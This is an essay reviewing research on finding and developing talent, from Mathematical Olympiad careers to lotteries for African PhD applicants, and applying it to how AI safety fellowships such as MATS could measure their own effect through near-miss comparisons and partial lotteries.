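The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for secondary school students. More than 100 countries each send up to six students, who work alone on the same six problems, worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the doctorates, publications and honours of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

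Among participants from the same country and year, each additional point was associated with a chance of earning a mathematics doctorate that was one percentage point higher, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Scoring 11 points higher (one standard deviation) was therefore associated with an 11 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, which 22% of the group earned. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones.

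Agarwal and Gaule also report that a gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a mathematics doctorate from a top-ten department. Only about nine of the 4,710 participants won one, so the exact multiple is unreliable. But gold medallists with doctorates published more and received more citations than graduates of those departments.

The appendix to *Invisible Geniuses* acknowledges that a high score might itself help a career by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. That effect would matter little to someone who only wants to find future mathematicians, but a lot to anyone who wants to know what a programme for talented children achieves.

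The best-known example is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT college entrance test because ordinary school tests were too easy to distinguish very good students from exceptional ones. High scorers could take faster and more advanced courses, and researchers have followed several thousand of them for decades. Even within the top 1%, higher scorers later earned more doctorates and patents.

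This is strong evidence that one early test can predict achievement decades later, but very little evidence that the courses helped, because the scores could predict achievement just as well if the courses had done nothing.

### The same score from a poorer country

Agarwal and Gaule mainly compare participants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. According to the paper, they also had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations.

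The last two figures are probably too high. The 34% for publications comes from a coefficient of −0.337 on the logarithm of publications plus one, which would ordinarily mean 29% fewer. If Agarwal and Gaule read the citation coefficient the same way, the corrected figure would be about 43%. Many participants presumably published nothing, so even the corrected percentages are unreliable, as are those for money raised in Start-Up Chile. The gap in doctorates is safer to quote.

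The paper estimates that participants would together produce 10% more publications and receive 17% more citations if those from poorer countries did as well as those from rich ones. It describes this as the loss from low-income countries, but the calculation also covers middle-income countries, which account for more than half of the increase in publications.

Agarwal and Gaule don't claim to know the cause. Students in poorer countries may face worse universities, or need a job that pays sooner than research does. They may have trained harder for the competition, in which case the same score would reflect less ability, but richer countries presumably have better training camps. Some may also have cared more about using a medal to get into university than about mathematics.

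The researchers searched online for the medallists and found no sign that those from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were more likely to be academics in other fields or to have visible jobs in industry. These medallists may still have done something else just as valuable, because the search would have missed anyone without an online profile.

All these people had already reached a national team. High-income countries have around 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the participants and 64% of the gold medallists. Africa has nearly 20% of the population and has won three gold medals, according to *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026). Mathematical ability seems very unlikely to be distributed that unevenly, so far more talent is probably lost before the competition than after it.

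### Children nobody refers

Large differences also exist within one rich country. *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and early test scores explained relatively little of the gap.

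Bell and colleagues attribute part of the gap to whether children grow up around inventors. Growing up among people who invent in a particular field makes a child more likely to invent in that field, and for girls only female inventors have this effect. Better schools alone would not obviously produce such a specific pattern, so Bell and colleagues think role models or personal networks are the more likely explanation.

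Women and people from poor families are as under-represented among inventors of important things as they are among inventors in general. If barriers deterred only people who would have invented something minor, they might do little harm, but the gap would then be smaller among inventors of important things. Bell and colleagues conclude that there are many "lost Einsteins", although a patent is a rough measure of invention and most research never produces one.

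Another way to find people is to test everyone. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education* (David Card and Laura Giuliano, 2016) studies a large school district in Florida where children needed a high IQ score to join the gifted programme. Most took the IQ test only if a parent or teacher referred them. In 2005 the district started giving every second-grader a short non-verbal reasoning test and referring the high scorers for the full IQ test.

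The district did not lower its standard for admission, yet many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified. Parents and teachers had been overlooking them, along with girls and children who were learning English. When the district later cut the screening to save money, the numbers fell back, which makes it less likely that something else caused the rise.

Finding these children is useful only if the programme then helps them, and whether it does is a separate question. A school district that tests everybody also has to pay for the additional places.

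### When access isn't enough

*Developing Math Talent Worldwide* reports a randomised trial of better teaching for talented students, wherever they live. National olympiad organisations nominated 620 students from 44 countries. About half got a place on an 18-week online course in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), taught by a company that has trained most of the American olympiad team. The others got an equivalent e-book and a study plan. Everyone could take a final exam, and each student in the top third won $500.

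Offering students the course raised their exam performance by 0.16 standard deviations. About half of the students with a place barely took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged. Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of 0.66 standard deviations for students who stayed engaged, assuming the offer helped only through active participation. Information known about students beforehand explained only about a tenth of the variation in engagement, so choosing students more carefully could not have prevented the low engagement.

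The course also did little to reduce inequality. Students in capital cities and in countries with a strong olympiad tradition gained more than the rest, perhaps because they had teachers and friends to discuss the problems with, though the trial did not test that explanation. Agarwal and Gaule co-founded the non-profit that ran the programme.

### Who can afford to go abroad

*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 610 former olympiad participants, most of whom had competed recently. Of those from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study in the United States as undergraduates, but only 25% did. Half stayed in their own country, though only 11% would have chosen to.

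Cost seems to have mattered more than immigration policy. Among people from developing countries who had not applied to American universities, 57% called tuition or living costs a very important reason. Only 11% to 15% of respondents said the same about the immigration climate. Asked to choose between a better university without funding and a slightly lower-ranked one with it, people from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely than others to choose the funded one.

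The survey is good evidence of what its respondents wanted, but the evidence on what moving would have done for them is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues also found that, among 2,200 older medallists, those in the United States had about five times as many citation-weighted publications as those who had stayed at home, after adjusting for country and score. Their advantage in citations over medallists who had migrated to other countries was less than two to one. The paper's summary says they were up to six times as productive as those other migrants, but the large multiples come from comparisons with people who stayed at home.

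Even the comparison between medallists who left and those who stayed is probably unfair to those who stayed. The researchers could not trace 45% of the medallists and counted all of them as having stayed at home. People who publish a lot are easy to trace, so this must have lowered the average for those who stayed. Universities also choose whom to admit and fund, partly on qualities that a score at 18 doesn't capture.

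An earlier version of *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023) estimates that scientific output would rise by 42% if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could. The published version puts the gain at up to 50%. Both estimates attribute the whole difference in output to moving and don't account for displacement. Borjas and Doran, whom the paper cites, found that Soviet mathematicians who arrived in America in the 1990s took opportunities from American mathematicians.

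### Helping African students apply

*Applying to International Opportunity* (Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen, 2026) directly tests the effects of money and advice. It studies the Graduate Applications International Network (GAIN), which helps African students apply for economics degrees, mostly in Europe and North America. Applying to 15 programmes, the number mentors typically recommend, costs around $2,400 including the necessary tests, or about 85% of a prospective applicant's annual income.

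GAIN first offers ten webinars to anyone interested. People who complete them and graduate in the top fifth of their class can apply for a mentor, who is usually a doctoral student, professor or researcher. GAIN also pays for tests and 5 to 16 applications. It admitted the strongest candidates directly and held a lottery among the next group, which it considered well qualified. In the two cohorts studied, 66 people won a place through the lottery and 56 did not.

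| Outcome in Europe or North America | Lottery losers | Effect of winning (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to at least one programme | 60% | +29 points (8) |
| Received at least one offer | 28% | +29 points (9) |
| Received a fully funded PhD offer | 2% | +14 points (6) |
| Enrolled in any programme | 16% | +15 points (9) |
| Enrolled in a PhD | 2% | +14 points (6) |
| Enrolled in a master's degree | 15% | 0 points (7) |

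Enrolment nearly doubled, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, with a plausible range from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 33. The evidence for an increase in PhDs is statistically stronger, although the 2% in the comparison group is one person. All three researchers have helped to run GAIN.

The programme did not get more people into master's degrees. Candidates whom GAIN had judged ready for a master's but not a PhD received more offers. Most of these offers came without funding, and the candidates could not take them up. Among people who had an offer and didn't enrol, 79% gave the cost of attending as a main reason. The trial also found no clear effect on predoctoral research jobs, which are paid and often lead to a PhD.

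The programme did not make people's applications noticeably stronger either. Winners' CVs and personal statements were no better than losers', and winners who took the GRE, a common entrance test, did not score clearly higher. Winners mainly sent more applications, as the students in the American high-school trial did. Since everyone had already attended the webinars, the trial did not test the effect of information alone.

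It also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the mentor. One in four mentors recommended their mentee to a university, and mentees whose mentors knew more about admissions enrolled more often. But GAIN did not assign mentors at random, so the mentors who knew more may have had stronger candidates.

About 40% of the lottery losers applied to no programme in Europe or North America, although GAIN had judged them good enough for its own. A university there that followed up its rejected applicants would have missed them. The trial included only people who had applied to GAIN, so it also misses anyone who never heard of GAIN or dropped out during the webinars.

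GAIN's selection favoured people who had already overcome some of these barriers. Of the candidates it admitted without a lottery, 42% had studied abroad, compared with 12% of the lottery groups, and their average income was about twice as high. Their enrolment rate was 47%, but the trial provides no estimate of how many would have enrolled anyway.

### Do safety fellowships lack applicants or places?

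MATS already receives about 18 applications for every place. Suppose a fellowship with 120 places spends money on outreach and attracts 1,000 more applicants, 15 of whom are good enough to get in. If it doesn't add places, they displace 15 people who would otherwise have got in. The field gains only the difference in ability between the two groups, which could be small. Paying for 15 more places would let the fellowship admit both groups, if it had enough mentors.

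Outreach is worth more if a few of the newcomers are far better than the people they replace. The olympiad results make this plausible, because differences in score mattered even among some of the world's best young mathematicians. Outreach also makes sense for a fellowship that can't fill its places or needs people with unusual backgrounds, such as security specialists who don't read AI safety websites.

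Recruiting olympiad medallists is less obviously a good idea. Agarwal and Gaule point out that olympiad problems have known solutions and short time limits, while researchers must also come up with their own ideas and questions. Medallists do well outside mathematics too, winning roughly 10% of the most prestigious science prizes according to Agarwal and Gaule's 2026 paper. But much safety work consists of writing software, running experiments, managing people or advising governments, and no study seems to have tested whether olympiad scores predict who is good at any of these. Choosing by medals would also carry over the competition's bias towards richer countries.

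The best-funded fellowships, such as MATS, already remove much of the cost of attending for people in poorer countries. The larger barrier may come earlier, when applicants need months of unpaid work and a computing budget to produce the research that gets them admitted. Small grants at that stage would be closer to what GAIN pays for than a bigger stipend would.

Visa problems can keep out people a fellowship has already admitted. In the olympiad survey, few people stayed away from American universities because of the immigration climate, but the survey dates from 2019 and covered undergraduate degrees. GAIN's more recent participants reported trouble with visas, and Adhar and colleagues mention travel bans, additional fees and long waits for appointments. If visas are the problem, advertising in more countries will mostly produce successful applicants who can't come. A fellowship could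 run a site in a country that more of them can enter. Running the fellowship online would avoid visas, but the combinatorics course suggests that many talented people drop out when they study online.

Introductory courses in AI safety could borrow the Florida district's approach at little cost. Organisers could give everyone on the course the same short research task and personally invite those who did best to apply for fellowships, rather than waiting for confident participants to apply. Some of those invited would probably never have applied on their own.

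## How could a safety fellowship measure its own effect?

A safety fellowship could use its existing application scores and public career records to compare the careers of people it admitted with those of people it nearly admitted. That would be cheap, but some selection bias would remain. Drawing lots for the last few places would remove that bias, although a single fellowship might need a decade to gather enough participants. Several small organisations close to AI safety have tried one approach or the other, but most had too few participants to learn much.

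### Earlier attempts

In 2011 the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a week-long camp in Berkeley. The announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, promised practice in applying rationality to participants' own lives and to reducing the risk of human extinction. The organisers considered choosing participants at random but decided to admit the 25 they most wanted. They used the applicants who had passed the first screening but failed the last as a control group, and noted which of them had come closest to being admitted.

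One organiser thought this comparison was fairer than it looked, because the camp had picked people for their past achievements and not for how much they might grow. Younger applicants had achieved less, so they were less likely to get in, but they probably had more room to improve. This argument is reasonable if the outcome is how much a person changes, but it doesn't work for careers, because people who have achieved more when they apply tend to get better jobs later anyway.

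The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over this kind of training, did randomise some places in 2012, admitting 15 applicants and keeping 17 as controls. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports that the same trial found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they can solve problems, but warns that a small trial with many outcomes easily produces flukes. Both the gains and the lack of visible improvement elsewhere are weak evidence, because a trial this small could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, enough to move an average person to at least the 84th percentile.

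CFAR planned another trial but seems never to have run it. Keys explains that randomising would have meant finding people who wanted to attend a workshop and then keeping them away for a year, so CFAR surveyed participants before and after instead. CFAR was also slow to report the first trial. A member of one of its control groups complained that the missing results made them trust the next study less. CFAR later acknowledged that it should have shared the results sooner.

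In 2023, 755 people applied for the residential course run by Leaf, a British programme that helps talented teenagers think about how to do good. Three months afterwards, Leaf and the psychologist Michael Noetel compared the students Leaf had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. They found some positive changes, but fewer than Leaf's managing director had hoped for given the cost. In response, Leaf stopped giving priority to residential courses and expanded its online ones.

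Leaf has not published the detailed results, and the course may have had effects that took longer than three months to appear. Leaf judged the online courses by application numbers and student feedback. It may therefore have replaced a course that did poorly in a demanding test with courses it had not tested as strictly, though the new courses were much cheaper.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a small charity that helps people find work in animal protection, went further than any of these programmes. It ran two preregistered randomised trials, one of an hour-long advice call and one of a nine-week online course. It warns that methodological difficulties make the results inconclusive. But since a small charity could run these trials, a fellowship that spends millions could run one too.

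### Following the near misses

Laura Thomas-Walters, whose audit found that no programme had published a follow-up of its rejected applicants, has proposed a study that would need no new cohort. Researchers would take the scores that fellowships gave past applicants and look up what those people did next.

The fellowship first has to decide what counts as success. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. Counting from the decision gives accepted and rejected applicants the same starting date, since rejected applicants never finish the fellowship. The definition should also settle awkward cases, such as a PhD on a related subject or a safety job at a company that mostly builds AI. Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the data can easily end up choosing whatever makes the fellowship look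 best.

Registering the plan in public prevents some of this. For example, the registry entry for *How Do International Service-learning Programs Change Students' Minds and Paths?*, a planned trial with 200 students in each group, lists the randomisation method, the smallest effect the trial should detect and the ethics approval date. A commenter on the audit worried that a fellowship could run the near-miss study privately and share it only if the results were flattering. Giving the scores to an outside researcher before anyone has looked up the careers would make that much harder.

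The next problem is permission, because applicants gave the fellowship their details to apply, not to take part in research. Thomas-Walters thinks the fellowship should either ask past applicants for consent or document why it has a legitimate interest in using the data, remove names before the analysis and report nothing about individuals. Asking for consent may reintroduce selection bias, since people still annoyed about a rejection may refuse. For future rounds, a consent box on the application form would be enough.

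The fellowship then takes everyone who scored within, say, ten points of the cutoff and groups them by its original decision. Someone who declined an offer still counts as admitted, and someone who was rejected in 2024 but got in a year later still counts as rejected. Removing those who reapplied and got in would take the most persistent applicants out of the comparison group.

Public profiles and conference proceedings are a better source than a questionnaire. Future Academy, a programme connected with the effective altruism movement, surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, and only 14 replied. Even among participants, the keenest people answer first. In CFAR's follow-up survey, the earliest tenth of invitees to reply had improved about three times as much as the other respondents. Keys estimates that non-response inflated the overall result only a little. But CFAR had a 69% response rate,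 which a fellowship is unlikely to get from people it turned down.

Fellows may be easier to find than rejected applicants, since fellowships list their alumni online. The searcher should therefore put the same effort into finding both groups, and count people who can't be traced as a separate category.

The person who judges whether a job counts as AI safety should not know which applicants got into the fellowship. Many fellows list it on their profiles, so one person could collect the records and delete any mention of it before a second classifies the jobs. A third could classify a sample of the same records to check how much the results depend on who does the classifying.

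Some of the difference between the groups will still come from selection. Suppose 60% of the admitted group work in AI safety after eighteen months, compared with 46% of the rejected group, and the admitted group's scores were ten points higher on average. If, within each group, people with scores ten points higher are 4 percentage points more likely to work in the field, then 4 of the 14 percentage points probably come from selection and 10 from the fellowship. A regression discontinuity analysis makes this correction but needs more people.

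### Drawing lots for the last places

A lottery doesn't need the correction. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) show the danger of going without one. They studied whether a university's learning community made first-year students more likely to stay. Their randomised trial found no detectable effect, while standard comparisons without randomisation found a large and statistically significant one. Students had chosen to enter the trial, so its result may not apply to everybody. Comparing near misses with people who barely got in should be more accurate than the standard comparisons, but nobody can know by how much without a lottery.

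The lottery can be limited to borderline applicants. Suppose a fellowship has 120 places and its reviewers agree on the best 100 applicants. For the last 20 places, they have 40 applicants they can't confidently rank. They draw 20 names, and the other 20 become the control group. GAIN chose some of its African economics applicants in much the same way.

Research funders have used partial lotteries for years. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots for one type of grant among proposals that reviewers had judged good enough. The Swiss National Science Foundation lets its panels draw lots when they can't choose between proposals close to the funding line, and the British Academy started choosing at random among good applications for small grants in 2022. These funders mainly wanted fairer or quicker decisions, but a draw also creates a comparison group at no extra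 cost.

A fellowship can use its reviewers' scores to identify applicants it can't reliably rank. If two reviewers score each application independently, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of eight points, the average of the two scores has a typical error of about four points. Applicants within four points of the cutoff could reasonably go into the draw. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation doesn't include any bias that both reviewers share.

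If the reviewers can't tell who deserves the last places more, choosing by a difference of one point is also partly a lottery, though an unacknowledged one. Some people still find an open lottery unfair to applicants who deserved a place. The fellowship should explain the rules before people apply. Another commenter on the audit suggested giving the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified but lost the draw. This would soften the rejection, and it would also change what the study measures. If employers trust the certificate, both groups have the same proof of quality, so any remaining gap comes from the fellowship's mentorship, contacts and money rather than from certification.

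### How many people would it take?

For two groups of equal size, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people in each group and p is the share who would succeed without the fellowship. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If half of the rejected applicants end up in AI safety and each group has 60 people, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.091, or about 26 percentage points. If the fellowship moved one fellow in ten into the field, the study would probably miss it.

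| Effect the study should detect | People per group, simple comparison or lottery | People per group, cutoff design |
|---|---|---|
| 26 points | 60 | 240 |
| 10 points | 390 | 1,600 |
| 8 points | 600 | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 6,300 |

The cutoff design needs about four times as many people because it has to use the same data to estimate both how outcomes rise with the score and how far they jump at the cutoff. The people who got in all have higher scores than the people who didn't, so the two are hard to tell apart. The required number grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between score and admission. With scores spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, r² is 3/4 and the factor is 4.

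Following more rejected applicants helps only up to a point. With 60 fellows and 180 near misses, the smallest detectable effect falls from 26 points to 21. Even an unlimited number of near misses would lower it only to 18, and applicants further from the cutoff are less comparable to fellows.

A lottery usually needs more people than the table suggests, because some people decline their offers and some of those rejected get in later. If an offer raises the chance of taking part by 80 percentage points instead of 100, a 10-point effect of the fellowship appears as an 8-point gap between the groups, and the lottery needs 600 people per group instead of 390.

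Few fellowships are large enough to do this alone. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time. MATS had trained roughly 446 people by late 2025, which would be enough to detect a 10-point effect if it could compare all of them with equally good near misses. But many of them will have scored far above the cutoff, and if only half were close to it, the smallest detectable effect would be about 13 points. A lottery for 20 places per round would need about 20 rounds to detect a 10-point effect, or ten years at two rounds a year.

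If ten fellowships each drew lots among twenty applicants for ten places twice a year, they would have 400 winners and 400 losers after two years, and could publish a result eighteen months later. They would need to agree on a definition of success and compare winners only with losers from the same programme and round. The combinatorics trial by Agarwal and Gaule recruited through many national olympiad organisations, so a study can be large even if no single organisation involved is large. The result would be an average across fellowships, so a very good fellowship could hide a useless one. Kairos, an organisation that supports newcomers to AI safety, is already building a shared database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to be included, which would provide part of what such a study needs.

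A pooled study could still miss an effect on the rarest and most valuable outcomes. If a fellowship raised the share of people who found an organisation from 2% to 4%, a study with 600 people per group would fail to detect the increase nearly half the time.

A result that isn't statistically significant can be useful if donors have decided beforehand how large an effect would justify the cost. Suppose a study with 390 people per group estimates an effect of 3 points, with a plausible range of −4 to 10. It can't show that the fellowship works. But if donors had set their minimum at 12 points, they could conclude that the fellowship doesn't justify its cost, because the whole range is below 12.

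### What would the study miss?

An organiser at ML4Good objected that its camps run mostly for their three best participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would not measure the camp's effect on those three. Replying to another commenter with a similar concern, Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. Either could be right, but if a camp leads a brilliant applicant to start a new line of research, that may be worth more than a dozen ordinary placements. An estimate at the cutoff is more useful for deciding whether to admit ten more people than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

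Angrist and Rokkanen (2015) developed a way to estimate effects further from the cutoff. Their study, *Wanna Get Away?*, looked at Boston's selective public schools, which admit pupils partly by exam score. They gathered other predictors of pupils' later results, such as earlier test scores. Then they checked, separately above and below the cutoff, whether the admission score still predicted later results after accounting for these predictors. If it doesn't, the remaining variation in the score is close to chance, and a researcher can compare a pupil well above the cutoff with a rejected pupil who has the same record. For children applying to enter in ninth grade, the effects far from the cutoff were much like those at the cutoff.

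A fellowship could try the same with applicants' publications, degrees and work experience. The method fails for participants whose records don't match any rejected applicant's, which may well be true of the three participants ML4Good cares most about. Interviewers also learn things about applicants that they don't record, so the matching can't account for them.

Ryan Kidd of MATS had a more practical objection to randomising. At MATS, volunteer mentors choose their own fellows. Kidd regards the mentors as the programme's main clients, says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and doubts that the best mentors would stay if MATS assigned them people they hadn't chosen. This is a good argument against a lottery across the whole programme, but a weaker one against asking mentors to flip a coin between two applicants they like equally. Mentors who never like two applicants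 equally could opt out.

The near-miss study requires no work from mentors, but their role complicates it. If each mentor has a separate shortlist, the programme has no single cutoff, and the natural comparison is between each mentor's last choice and runner-up. Some runners-up will have joined another mentor in the same cohort, so they can't serve as controls. A mentor who has talked to both people may also have had good reasons for choosing one over the other, like the interviewers at the National Institutes of Health.

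Kidd also thinks that the results would come too late. He expects AI as capable as people within a few years, describes MATS as being in a "wartime mentality", and notes that its most valuable results, such as new organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after a cohort ends. A lottery that starts now does have this problem. Thomas-Walters rightly answered that urgency favours her design, because it uses cohorts that have already finished and makes no future cohort worse. As of October 2026, everyone a fellowship accepted or rejected before April 2025 has passed the eighteen-month mark, and her study would probably take only weeks.

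Kidd suggested faster measures, such as having experts grade what fellows produce by the end of the programme. The grades could help mentors choose better fellows next time, but they can't show what the fellowship added, because rejected applicants produce nothing for the experts to grade.

Another commenter argued that young programmes should spend their money on improving rather than on measurement, since they surely do no harm. But if good mentors are as scarce as Kidd believes, a fellowship that adds little does harm by using up their time.

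Some critics doubt that application scores are meaningful. In the discussion of the audit, a hiring manager pointed out that a reviewer may use the same label for different qualities from one year to the next. Yale's effective altruism group found no correlation between its interview scores and how involved its fellows later became, and stopped recommending that other groups be selective. But its evidence was weak, since the data from one term were consistent with anything from a moderate negative correlation (−0.37) to a strong positive one (0.69). The data also covered only people who had been admitted, so the scores could still separate good applicants from bad ones even if they did little to distinguish among the good ones.

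The less the scores near the cutoff reflect real ability, the more admission there resembles a lottery, and the fairer it is to compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below. One senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers twice, early on and again later. The ratings hardly changed on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who ended up doing best had first been rated "below average". Thomas-Walters concludes that the order of applicants close to a cutoff is nearly random. That seems plausible, although the evidence is one person's ratings of people who had already entered the field.

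### Measuring time saved

Kidd's main defence of MATS is that it gets strong people into the field sooner, which a yes-or-no outcome at eighteen months could miss. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the time until a person's first job in the field is visible in public records too. A study can find the share of each group working in AI safety every month after the decision, and then add up the monthly gaps:

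average months gained per person = sum over months of (share of admitted group in the field − share of rejected group in the field)

Suppose the gap is 20 percentage points in each of the first twelve months after the fellowship, 10 points in each of the next twelve, and zero after that. The fellowship has then added 12 × 0.2 + 12 × 0.1 = 3.6 months of AI safety work per person. For 100 fellows, that is 30 years, but a study that measured the gap only at the end of the third year would find no effect. Evaluators should exclude the months of the fellowship itself, or report them separately, because fellows are by definition in the field during that time.

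This calculation would test Kidd's claim fairly and quantify a benefit that MATS has so far measured by asking alumni. In its 2024 survey, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

### When rejected applicants go elsewhere

Many people who are rejected from one fellowship join another. Of the 14 rejected applicants who replied to Future Academy, four had done something similar. The share is probably higher in AI safety now because so many fellowships are running. A small effect may therefore mean only that the alternatives are good, as in the College Possible trial.

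Suppose 70% of lottery winners and 60% of losers end up in the field, and 40% of the losers joined another fellowship that works equally well. Because those losers benefited as much as the winners did, the 10-point gap is only 60% of a fellowship's effect compared with no fellowship. The full effect is about 17 percentage points.

Even 10 points would overstate what this fellowship offers an applicant who could easily get in elsewhere. The right number for a donor depends on whether the other fellowships are full. If they are, a loser who gets into one takes a place from somebody else, who may take a place from a third person, and so on until someone goes without. One more place then means one more person with a fellowship, and adds close to 17 points, provided that person would gain as much as the others. If the other programmes have empty places, as ML4Good does when too few applicants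 meet its standard, one more place adds only about 10 points.

A fellowship can find out which case it is in by recording what its rejected applicants did next, including which other programmes they joined, and by asking those programmes whether they turned anyone away.
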